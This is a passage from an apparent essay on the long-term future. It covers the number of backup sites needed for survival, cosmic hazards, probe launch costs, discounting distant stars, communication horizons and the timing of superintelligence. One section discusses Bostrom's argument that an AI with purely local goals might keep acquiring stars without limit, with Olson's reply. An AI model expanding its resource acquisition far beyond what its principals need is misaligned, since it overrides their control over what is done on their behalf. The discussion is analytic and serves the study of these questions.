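If N never changes, every factor is the same number below 1, so the product shrinks to zero. For example, if each of three sites has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any given century, the chance of losing all three in the same century is one in a million. The chance that this has happened at least once passes one half after about 70 million years.

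The number of sites therefore has to grow, but it can grow extremely slowly. As long as no single factor is zero, the product stays above zero if the sum

µᴺ⁽¹⁾ + µᴺ⁽²⁾ + µᴺ⁽³⁾ + …

is finite. Sandberg and Armstrong show that logarithmic growth is enough. They set N(t) = logₐ(t), where a is a number between 1 and 1/µ. By the rules of logarithms, µ to the power logₐ(t) equals t to the power logₐ(µ). Because a is less than 1/µ, the exponent logₐ(µ) is below −1, and adding up t to any power below −1 gives a finite total. With µ = 0.01 and a = 10, the exponent is −2 and the terms shrink like 1/t². If a were 1,000, the exponent would be −⅔, the sum would grow without limit, and all the sites would eventually fail together.

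The formula gives no sites at all at t = 1, so the count has to start later. Sites also come in whole numbers. Rounding the logarithm down gives three sites after 1,000 centuries and nine after a billion centuries:

| Centuries since the start | Sites | Chance per century of losing all | Chance over the whole span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 per cent |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.09 per cent |
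| 100,000 to 1 million | 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.009 per cent |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 9 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0000009 per cent |

Each span is ten times as long as the one before, but its risk per century is a hundred times lower. The total risk from the thousandth century onwards is about 1 per cent. Most of that comes before the ten-thousandth century, so an extra site early on is worth much more than one added later. Having three sites from the beginning would add only 0.1 per cent to the risk for the first thousand centuries.

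People with limited fuel need to survive only until it runs out. The Sun's hydrogen would last about 3 × 10²¹ centuries if each person used 10,000 watts. Nine sites would almost certainly all fail at once at some point in that time, but twelve would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of doing so.

People can also make each site safer instead of building more. Sandberg and Armstrong show that if the danger to a site falls faster than 1/t, even a single site has some chance of lasting forever. For example, if the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and then falls as 1/t², it adds up to 1.6 per cent over all time. But engineering may be unable to reduce some dangers below a certain level.

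### Losses that strike together

Real sites would not fail independently. For example, all those around the same unstable star would be destroyed along with it. In Sandberg and Armstrong's simplest case, a fraction of the sites always survive or fail together, so they count as one. If half the sites are linked, it takes 16 to match nine independent ones, and if 90 per cent are linked, it takes 80. The number needed still grows only with the logarithm of time.

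Adding sites helps much less against common-mode risk, meaning a danger that would destroy all of them at once. Suppose the chance of such a danger striking is one in a million each century. A third site would cut the total risk per century from about 101 in a million to two in a million. A fourth would cut it to 1.01 in a million, and no number of sites could bring it below one in a million. At that rate, the danger would strike after 100 million years on average, killing everyone with nearly all their fuel unused.

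Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks, which threaten many sites at once, to dominate in practice. Some would come from the backup system, which might fail to detect the loss of a site or might restore a damaged copy. If the same AI ran every site, a single flaw in it could wreck them all. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent management systems, with a further system to replace any that break. Building the sites differently should also help, and it requires design effort rather than more space.

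Other common-mode risks come from outside. To have a good chance of using up the Sun's hydrogen, people would need to keep the combined risk from all such dangers well below one in 10²¹ per century. Nobody could confirm by observation that the risk was that low. Some shared danger would probably end these lives long before a shortage of stars did.

### What distance does against natural dangers

The Sun's ageing is the most predictable danger. Harry estimates that the brightening Sun will end life on Earth's surface in about a billion years, but in the climate model in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026), some plants survive for up to 1.8 billion years. In about 5 billion years, the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core and begin to swell into a red giant. At its peak, it will be nearly 2,800 times as bright as it is now.

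People could escape all this without leaving the Solar System. At 53 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, well beyond Neptune, the red giant at its brightest would give them as much sunlight as the Earth gets today. They could also slow the Sun's ageing. Scoggins and Kipping find that removing mass from the Sun each year, equal to about a fiftieth of the dwarf planet Ceres, would add 6 to 10 billion years to its main hydrogen-burning phase. People who used stored hydrogen for energy would hardly need either measure.

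Exploding stars require much larger distances. Astronomers generally estimate that a supernova could badly damage the Earth's ozone layer from some tens of light years away. Explosions that close probably happen no more than a few times in a billion years. If the range is 50 light years, two sites more than 100 light years apart can never both be within reach of the same supernova, and 200 light years leaves a good margin. Some collapsing stars also emit narrow beams of gamma rays that could do harm from thousands of light years away. Thick shielding would protect against those better than distance would, and a stored mind does not need an ozone layer. The danger should also decline, because the heaviest stars explode young and Sandberg and colleagues expect star formation to die out over one to ten billion years.

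A merger with the Andromeda galaxy is less certain than it once seemed. *Apocalypse When?* (2024) put the chance of one in the next 10 billion years at close to 50 per cent. *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used newer measurements of Andromeda's motion and put the chance at 90 per cent, with a merger most likely about 6.5 billion years from now. Uncertainty about that motion still allows anything from 65 to 100 per cent. Hardly any stars would collide, because they are so far apart. A burst of star formation followed by more supernovae is a likelier danger, but placing sites a few hundred light years apart already guards against supernovae.

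Over about 10¹⁹ years, chance encounters between stars will break up the galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues expect many stars to escape into intergalactic space and the central black hole to swallow the rest. People with their own fuel would lose little by drifting away, so they need only stay away from the centre.

Vacuum decay is the one danger here that might justify settling other galaxies. Empty space may be metastable, meaning it could drop into a lower-energy state. If this happened anywhere, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues asked 20 physicists how likely it is that space is metastable. The average answer was 45.6 per cent, but seven said 10 per cent or less and seven said 70 per cent or more. Part of the uncertainty is about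 the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), some estimates of this mass are compatible with a stable vacuum, while another points fairly strongly to a metastable one.

Even a metastable vacuum would almost certainly outlast everyone. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, calculate a rate of about 10⁻⁸⁷¹ decays per billion years in a cube of space 3.3 billion light years across. The exponent is uncertain by a few hundred, which makes no practical difference, but undiscovered physics could change the rate enough to matter.

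A distance of hundreds of light years would not protect anyone, since the decay would cross it in centuries. But the expansion of space will carry clusters of galaxies out of one another's reach, in about 120 billion years by an estimate Sandberg and colleagues cite. A decay that began in one cluster after that could never reach another. On Baratella and colleagues' figures, this protection would be worth little. It would be worth more if technology could set off a decay, but 11 of the 20 physicists in Stone and colleagues' study gave that no chance.

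Distance also makes lost sites slower to replace. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 20 centuries to cross 200 light years, and in that time each of the other sites has an 18 per cent chance of failing. With 20 centuries as the period in the survival formula, people would need about 31 sites instead of twelve to survive as long as the Sun's hydrogen lasts. To survive 10³⁴ years with a 1 per cent chance of failure, they would need about 45. If the sites were 200 light years apart, all 45 would fit into a region less than 1,000 light years across, about a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way.

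### Waiting for a colder universe

People who run as simulations could make their fuel last longer by computing somewhere cold. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors.

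Sandberg and colleagues propose that an advanced civilisation might therefore "aestivate", as some animals do through a hot summer. It would gather its resources, shut down and wait for space to cool. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). As space expands, this will fall to a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as now. By this reckoning, converting the Earth's mass alone into energy then would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe today.

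The full gain is hardly usable, because heat escapes so slowly at such temperatures that a computer the size of a supercluster would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic stopping point is 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the background will reach in about 270 billion years. Each joule could then still power 270 million times as much computation as it can now. Simulated people could switch themselves off until then and experience no delay. Biological people would gain nothing by waiting, because they have to stay warm.

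Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that waiting is unnecessary because the heat from erasing bits can go into any matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, rather than into the background radiation. The universe is full of such matter. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the waste heat into the cold one. The number of bits this can erase depends on how far the two objects are from reaching a common temperature, not on the temperature of the sky. In their model, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference.

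If Sandberg and colleagues are right, a civilisation with limited wants could stay at home and wait, though they warn that more expansive neighbours might turn up. If Bennett and colleagues are right, it need not wait, but there is an added reason to control as much matter as possible, because even matter with no usable energy could hold waste heat. That reason matters only to someone who wants as much computation as they can get.

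Such a person would have to start gathering matter early, before the expansion of space put other galaxies out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that ships sent out at nearly the speed of light could bring back about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster. Bringing it back would use up more than 90 per cent of the matter the ships reached. If the ships could not burn thin gas or dark matter, they would bring back roughly a hundredth as much.

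Storing fuel at home is less urgent. A star turns less than 0.1 per cent of its mass into energy over its lifetime, so people who could convert any matter completely into energy would lose almost nothing by letting it shine. Those who depended on fusion would lose more, but the Sun fuses only about one part in 73 billion of its hydrogen each year.

Much of the useful cold is also already available. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, points out that a joule can erase thirty times as many bits at 10 kelvin as at room temperature. A computer 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is would cool to about 12 kelvin without refrigeration. Bostrom's figure for a human brain was 10¹⁷ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at 10 kelvin, a simulated person would need about a hundredth of a milliwatt, and all 8.2 billion people would need 80 kilowatts. The Sun's hydrogen would then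 last 4 × 10³² years. Real computers would use more energy, but even if they used a million times as much, the hydrogen would last 4 × 10²⁶ years.

### What longevity alone would fund

If their computers ran at Landauer's limit, simulated people would need the hydrogen of about 28 Suns to live for 10³⁴ years. They would want to keep backups at about 45 sites for safety anyway. If each site had a star like the Sun, those stars would supply more than enough hydrogen.

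People with 45 sites would have little reason to build many more. Each extra site cuts the remaining chance of losing everything by about four fifths, so a 46th would lower it from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and ten more after that would make it negligible. Any remaining danger would then come from something that struck every site at once, and people would do better to spend their resources on finding and removing faults the sites share.

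Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues for spreading much further. He says that once AI can run industry in space, sending out probes to preserve life and knowledge will take too few resources and be too useful to refuse. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about what 8.2 billion people would use in half a second at 10,000 watts each. He imagines one probe for each of the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years, and eventually up to a billion outposts as some probes build others. The probes would take little energy, but they would add almost nothing to the safety of people who already have several dozen well-separated sites.

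Biological people at 10,000 watts each have a stronger reason to expand, since every extra Sun's worth of hydrogen gives them another 3 × 10²³ years. To claim all 30 billion Suns' worth, they would have to care about years that distant and collect the hydrogen before stars burn it. Bright stars use up their hydrogen within a few billion years, but the smallest stars last for trillions.

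## How far expansion pays: launch costs, travel time and the cosmic horizon

People who could use the hydrogen of 30 billion Suns would still have to decide whether it was worth fetching, as would anyone who wanted more copies, more computing or another backup. Each settlement takes years to reach, and whatever it produces takes more years to come back. This wait is a much bigger obstacle than the energy needed for launch, which looks surprisingly small. Beyond a certain distance, nothing can come back.

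### What it costs to reach a galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out what it would take to send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and to automate any task. A one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg think that a machine weighing 30 grams with its AI could land on an asteroid and use the material there to build whatever it needed, including more probes.

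The energy would come from the Sun, through a swarm of collectors made from the planet Mercury. Construction would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of their energy would be used to launch rock and metal into space, where machines would turn it into more collectors, which would send power back to speed up the digging. Each batch of material would take five years to process, but the swarm would keep doubling, so Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

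Electromagnetic guns powered by the swarm would then fire the probes, which would need engines only for stopping. A nuclear fission rocket expels exhaust at about 4 per cent of the speed of light, so stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light would take a craft of about 31 tonnes, and stopping it from 80 per cent would take one of 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each speed to a suitable engine. They also send spare probes in case some hit dust on the way.

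| Braking engine | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 per cent | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80 per cent | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 per cent | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The times assume that the swarm surrounds the Sun, turns a third of its light into useful power and uses all of that power for the launches. Taking Mercury apart would use more energy than launching the fission probes, but people who wanted their share of the Sun's energy would have to build something like the swarm anyway.

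Half an hour of the Sun's output would still supply 8.2 billion people with 10,000 watts each for about 260 million years. But a person who owned an equal share of the Sun's output could send a pair of fission probes to one galaxy by saving that share for a day and a half. A million enthusiasts could send probes to all 116 million galaxies by saving their shares for less than six months.

Armstrong and Sandberg name two weak points in their design: rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. If the fission exhaust were 10 per cent slower, each craft would have to be more than four times as heavy. Dust could be a bigger problem, because the number of probes needed to get one through rises exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. Ten times as much dust would raise that number from about 30 per galaxy to nearly 10¹⁵ at 99 per cent of light speed, and from under two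 to at most a thousand at half the speed of light.

The 30-gram machine is also a guess. An older and much more cautious design for a self-replicating probe has a payload of 500 tonnes. With that payload, the fission launches would take 938 years of the swarm's power. A million enthusiasts would have to save their shares for nearly 8 million years to supply that much energy. The launches would still use only about as much energy as a hundred-millionth of the Sun's hydrogen could supply.

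If probes can copy themselves, the sender doesn't have to launch a separate one for each settlement. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, says that starting such an expansion takes "exactly one probe". Another of Olson's papers, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), considers a civilisation that already occupies a whole galaxy and has no objection to spreading. If probes use almost none of its resources, it would expand further even if only one of its 100 billion solar systems had a mild wish to do so.

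This supports the idea that living people might settle far more of space than they could use. A few people who want to collect galaxies, or who want humanity to be everywhere, could pay for the settlement themselves if nobody stopped them. But this doesn't show that the other eight billion people would gain anything.

### The case for staying compact

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues that advanced civilisations are more likely to perfect what they have than to spread. He contrasts two simplified models: an "empire-state", which keeps taking over stars and adding people, and a "city-state", which stays in its own planetary system, and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and concentrates on using its resources well. A city-state may still send small probes to watch the rest of the galaxy, much as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad.

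He doubts that travel between stars will ever be cheap unless physics allows shortcuts such as wormholes. He also thinks that Spain and Portugal's colonies cost more than they brought in, and that costs would soar if someone else already occupied the destination. But he doesn't estimate what a probe would cost, and Armstrong and Sandberg's later figures suggest that energy isn't the problem. A probe that builds everything from an uninhabited asteroid would also avoid the colonial powers' costs of supplying distant garrisons and fighting the people who lived there.

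Ćirković is more persuasive about what a civilisation would gain from spreading out. Distance slows communication, which makes it harder for the parts of a civilisation to work together efficiently. There may also be much more energy close to home. He points out that the gravity of a collapsed star offers at least ten times as much energy as the star released by fusion. By Ord's figures, matter falling into a black hole gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, about eight times what fusing the same mass of hydrogen would yield. People who could use this energy would have less need of other stars.

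He also argues that the wish to expand comes from evolution. Animals fill every available habitat because natural selection favours those that do, but a civilisation of uploaded minds would have no genes to pass on and no ecological rivals. This may well be true of minds that have had a million years to change, but evolution has already shaped living principals. If some of them want empires, an AI that serves them would have to deal with those wants as they are, and uploading doesn't by itself remove ambition.

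Ćirković's remaining evidence is that astronomers have seen no galactic empires. Armstrong and Sandberg also draw on this observation, calculating that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached Earth from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. But the observation is poor evidence about anyone's motives. Civilisations may prefer to stay small, but astronomers would also see no empires if there were no other civilisations nearby.

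### What a distant star is worth to someone who has to wait

The return on a settlement depends on how long people have to wait for it. The discount rate, ρ (rho), is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year of delay. People might discount because they are impatient, or because they may die before the benefit arrives. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in a century is worth 37 per cent as much as the same benefit now.

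Suppose that probes leave in every direction today at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, and that each settlement sends something valuable home by radio or laser as soon as it is established. For a star r light years away, the probe takes r/v years to get there and the signal takes r years to get back. The total delay is r × (1/v + 1) years, so the star is worth

e^(−kr), where k = ρ × (1/v + 1),

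compared with a nearby star that pays off at once.

The next step is to add up all the stars. If there are n stars per cubic light year, a thin shell at distance r with thickness dr contains 4πr²n dr of them. Multiplying this by the value of each star and adding up the shells gives

∫ 4πn r² e^(−kr) dr = 8πn/k³,

with r running from zero to infinity. This is the value of every star in an endless, evenly filled space, measured in nearby stars. It is finite because the discount factor eventually shrinks faster than the shells grow.

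Near the Sun, the density of stars, n, is about 0.004 per cubic light-year. At half the speed of light, k is 3ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. If that rate is 1 per cent, all the stars together are worth about 3,700 nearby ones (0.1005/0.000027). At 3 per cent, they are worth about 140.

| Speed (share of light speed) | ρ = 0.1 per cent | ρ = 1 per cent | ρ = 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 76,000 | 76 | 3 |
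| 50 per cent | 3.7 million | 3,700 | 140 |
| 99 per cent | 12 million | 12,000 | 460 |

Faster ships help only up to a point, because the signal home can't travel faster than light. Raising their speed from half the speed of light to nearly the speed of light roughly triples the total. If people wanted the star's matter or fuel instead of a signal, and it came back at the probe's outbound speed, k would be 2ρ/v, and the total would be worth only about 1,600 stars instead of 3,700.

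The density of stars varies, although the formula treats it as uniform. At half the speed of light and a rate of 1 per cent, this hardly matters, because 95 per cent of the value comes from within about 210 light years. At 0.1 per cent, more than 40 per cent of the value would have to come from over 1,000 light years away. The main disc of the Milky Way is only about 1,000 light years thick, so in many directions the stars run out before that distance, and the formula's figure of 3.7 million is too high. At 0.01 per cent the formula gives 3.7 billion, but treating the disc as a flat sheet reduces this to about 280 million. The formula also fails for very slow probes or very impatient people, because most of the value would then have to come from within four light years, where there are no other stars.

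Space beyond the Milky Way is mostly empty. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a signal from a settlement there would reach Earth 7.5 million years after a launch at half the speed of light. Even at a discount rate of 0.001 per cent a year, a trillion stars in Andromeda would be worth far less than a billionth of one nearby star.

These totals show what the stars are worth together, but living people would decide on each one separately. Suppose someone values stars simply for their light. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, an endless supply of sunlight is worth as much as 100 years of it delivered at once, or about 1.2 × 10³⁶ joules. One of the 35-tonne fission probes takes about 2.9 × 10²¹ joules of sunlight to launch. A star like the Sun therefore repays its probe about 4 × 10¹⁴ times over if the benefit is immediate. With the delay, it still repays the probe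 as long as

r < ln(4 × 10¹⁴)/0.03 ≈ 1,120 light years.

Perhaps 20 million stars lie within that distance, at most about 0.02 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way. Each would be worth sending a probe to, but together they are worth only about as much as 3,700 nearby stars.

Cheaper launches would not extend this limit very far. A probe that cost a tenth as much would add 77 light years. A 500-tonne payload would make the launch about 17 million times as expensive, and the limit would still be about 570 light years. Estimates of launch costs could therefore be wrong by a factor of millions without changing the rough scale of the limit. A small change in the discount rate matters much more, and it also affects how soon people would want to begin.

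### People who do not mind waiting

A discount rate of 1 per cent may be too high for simulated people. Sandberg and colleagues point out that those who switched themselves off during the wait would have little reason to be impatient. A disaster could still destroy them while they were off, however, and a constant yearly risk of death affects the calculation in the same way as a discount rate.

Suppose this risk is one in a million per century, or one in 100 million per year, the figure used earlier for a danger that strikes every backup at once. Ord uses an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cube one million light years on a side. By the same formula, at half the speed of light, all the galaxies out there are together worth about as much as 840 nearby ones, and most of that value comes from within 200 million light years. This figure is rough, because galaxies are clumped at distances below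 about 300 million light years. It is a vast expansion by ordinary standards, but still a tiny part of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe.

The limits set by the expansion of space begin to matter only if people expect to survive for tens of billions of years, which requires a yearly risk of death of about one in ten billion or less.

### The horizon

In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) works out which settlements could ever contact the galaxy they came from. He gives distances between galaxies as they are today, before any further expansion of space, and puts the radius of the affectable universe at 16.6 billion light years, close to Ord's 16.5 billion.

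Olson treats this limit, R_max, as a budget. Every stage of a mission uses up the distance that light could have covered in the same time. A probe that travels a distance R at speed v therefore uses R/v of the budget, and each signal between the settlement and home uses another R. If the settlement and home can exchange exactly n signals, one after another, before the budget runs out, then

R/v + nR = R_max, so R = vR_max/(1 + vn).

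Olson calls this distance R_n. R_0 is vR_max, the furthest a probe can ever get. R_1 is vR_max/(1 + v), the furthest away a new settlement can be and still get a message home. R_2 is the furthest away it can be and also receive a reply.

At half the speed of light, probes can eventually reach 8.3 billion light years, but only settlements within 5.5 billion light years can signal home. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the region within signalling range is 1/(1 + v)³ of the reachable volume, where v is the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. In this case, that is about 30 per cent.

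| Speed (share of light speed) | Furthest settlement (billion light years) | Furthest that can signal home (billion light years) | Share of volume that can never signal home | Galaxies that can signal home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.7 | 1.5 | 25 per cent | 13 million |
| 26 per cent | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50 per cent | 150 million |
| 50 per cent | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70 per cent | 650 million |
| Nearly 100 per cent | 16.6 | 8.3 | 87.5 per cent | 2.2 billion |

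The galaxy counts use Ord's unrounded estimate of 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. Faster probes increase the number of galaxies that can signal home, but they leave a larger share of the settled volume out of contact. Someone who cared only about what came back would therefore prefer fast probes but send them to fewer places than they could reach.

Messages between the Milky Way and most of these galaxies would be slow, and the expansion of space would eventually cut them off. NGC 300, which Olson gives as the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours), is about 6 million light years away. It could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way before the cutoff. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70. Galaxies within the Local Group face no such limit because gravity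 holds them together.

Olson assumes that settlement spreads outwards at a constant speed. A probe launched only once can't maintain that speed, because the expansion of space gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) reports that a probe launched once at half the speed of light could get no further than about 4 billion light years. If it kept stopping to refuel and accelerate again, it could get nearly twice as far, which would put about seven times as many galaxies in reach. This is partly why Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts, which assume single launches, are lower than Olson's distances would suggest.

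### Bringing matter home, or moving to where it is

People who want fuel need matter brought home, not just a signal. On Olson's assumptions, if the matter returns at the same speed v as the probe went out, a round trip to distance R uses 2R/v of the budget. The matter can therefore come from at most vR_max/2 away, half as far as the probes can go. So people can bring matter home from at most one eighth of the volume they can settle, whatever their speed. Near the speed of light, that eighth contains about 2 billion galaxies.

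Moving stars over such distances would be extremely difficult. In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) imagines a civilisation that surrounds stars with collectors and uses their light to propel them towards its home. If all the light's energy were converted into kinetic energy, a star like the Sun would reach 1.2 per cent of the speed of light after a billion years. Hooper does not explain how the civilisation would achieve this. Mirrors that simply reflected the light in one direction would give the star less than a hundredth of that speed.

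Very heavy stars would burn out before they arrived, and very light ones would be too dim to outrun the expansion of space. The best candidates have between 20 and 100 per cent of the Sun's mass. Hooper finds that a civilisation moving stars at up to 10 per cent of light speed could collect them from up to about 210 million light years away, a quarter of the distance Olson's budget would allow at that speed. Collecting these stars would still give the Local Group several thousand times as much starlight 30 billion years from now as it would otherwise have.

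Multiplying a person's energy by 3,000 would be a huge gain for someone with a linear preference. On the logarithmic curve, it adds about 8 units of well-being, compared with the 30.6 they gain from a share of the Sun. If they had to wait 30 billion years for the extra energy, even a one-in-a-billion yearly risk of death would make it worth practically nothing.

Moving the people would be much easier. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) suggests that civilisations should travel to a rich cluster of galaxies, where gravity has already gathered the fuel and will hold it together. Ord's example is the Virgo cluster, which is about 50 million light years away and has around 1,000 galaxies. If people can run as simulations, the ship could be small. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain take up about 100 terabytes, and that a gram of diamond could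 in theory store 5 × 10²² bits. By those figures, the data for everyone alive today would fit into about 130 grams of diamond.

Moving to Virgo would take 100 million years at half the speed of light, though the passengers would not notice. Olson measures all distances from where the beneficiaries live, so people who moved to Virgo, or sent copies there, would be in contact with a different set of galaxies.

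### Does a purely local goal justify taking everything?

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even an AI with purely local goals might expand without limit. In a passage Olson quotes, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to strengthen the planet's defences. These additions might soon be of very little use, but Bostrom expects the effort needed to acquire more resources to keep falling as well, so the process might go on indefinitely.

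This applies to an AI that serves living people, since their interests are also a local goal if they stay at home. Limited wants therefore don't guarantee limited expansion. Someone satisfied with one planet may still prefer a 99.9999 per cent chance of keeping it to a 99.999 per cent chance, and their AI may use another thousand stars to make that small improvement.

Olson replies that the benefit is exactly zero beyond R_1, rather than shrinking gradually forever, because by the time a settlement exists there, nothing it does can affect home. A computer beyond R_1 can't send its results back. A fortress there can't protect home, because an enemy still there when it was built would also be too late to reach home. If launching even one probe uses any resources, an AI with purely local goals should stop before R_1. If its probes travel near the speed of light, this rules out seven eighths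 of the volume it could otherwise settle.

In practice, expansion should stop much earlier. A message from a settlement exactly at R_1 would never arrive. One sent from nine tenths of that distance would arrive about 40 billion years from now, stretched and weakened by the journey. By then the AI would have had a very long time to solve the same problem with nearby computers. Bostrom's argument therefore works best for the first few stars or galaxies, where results could come back soon enough to be useful. Going on to R_1 would make sense only if costs kept falling faster than benefits over billions of light years, which seems unlikely if people discount the future at all.

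The zero applies only to benefits that must reach home. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish between values that require contact and values that don't. Shared knowledge across a civilisation is of the first kind, so expansion far beyond the home supercluster adds little to it. But if what matters is that happy or beautiful things exist, they are worth just as much where no one at home can see them. Someone who cares about every copy of themselves, or who wants shrines in distant galaxies, could therefore value settlements beyond R_1. So could people who want to leave a legacy, whom Olson compares to people who care about their great-great-grandchildren without expecting to meet them.

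### Colonies that decide for themselves

Expansion could continue past R_1 even if nobody at home gains from settlements beyond it. Olson points out that the settlers of each galaxy might have their own reasons to settle the nearest empty ones. A settlement just inside R_1 is almost out of contact with the Milky Way, but the neighbouring galaxies may be only a few million light years away. Its people could exchange signals with settlements there for a long time and perhaps use those galaxies' resources. Settlers there could have similar reasons to go further, so expansion could continue one step at a time until no probe could reach another galaxy.

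This process doesn't require agreement across the whole civilisation. The settlements could forget why the first probes set out and develop completely different goals, and the expansion would continue as long as each one expected some benefit from the next step. An expansion that serves only the home galaxy is much more fragile, because every settlement has to keep working for people it will never meet and stop expanding when those people no longer benefit.

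If only living people's interests count, how far settlement spreads therefore depends partly on who runs the settlements and what they want. There is no reason for a machine that collects energy and sends results to Earth to go further, but uploaded people may want more room or more copies of themselves. A single launch that was worthwhile for people on Earth could then lead to the settlement of billions of galaxies that no one on Earth had any reason to pay for.

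The method of travel affects how likely this is. If probes move between stars and galaxies in short hops, there are many generations of settlements, and each could change its aims. Armstrong and Sandberg expect most probes to fly directly to their targets, so that two or three successive launches would be enough to reach every star. They think the original senders could keep control more easily with so few generations, although whether distant colonies would stay loyal is a separate question. Senders who wanted the expansion to stop somewhere would have to build that instruction into the probes before launch.

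## How soon living people would want expansion to begin

People who might gain from settling space could want to speed up work on the medicine that would keep them alive, on spacecraft, or on both. The case for speeding up the medicine is much stronger than the case for speeding up the spacecraft.

### Hurrying to stay alive

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk living people should accept to prevent most of these deaths with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He counts only people who already exist, and he leaves out uploading and considers only better medicine. He assumes that superintelligence will either kill everyone at once or cut everyone's yearly risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average person's remaining life from about 40 years to 1,400.

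Let x be the chance that it goes badly. Launching immediately then gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97 per cent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (here 1/40 and 1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life also becomes twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent. If the medicine adds only 20 years and life gets no better, it falls to 33 per cent.

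This compares launching now with never launching. Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom also models a risk that falls by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying. In the simplest version, expected lifespan is greatest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s),

where s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, s is 0.105 and the best moment comes at a risk of 18.6 per cent. Beyond that point, another year of waiting would cost more lives than the extra safety could be expected to save. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch, since in one case the work is soon done and in the other waiting achieves little.

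*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following waiting times for safety progress of 10 per cent a year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Risk starts at 20 per cent | Risk starts at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3 per cent discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years |
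| Diminishing returns to life, γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting delays the launch in the second row because it shrinks the value of the later centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting instead brings the launch forward, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, this reversal happens when life after the launch is about 1.23 times as good as it is now.

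The γ in the last row works as it did for consumption, but applies to years of life. When γ is 0.26, a value Bostrom takes from health economics, a life twice as long is only about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with this preference would want at least a 60 per cent chance of success before risking their life to double its length.

He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely.

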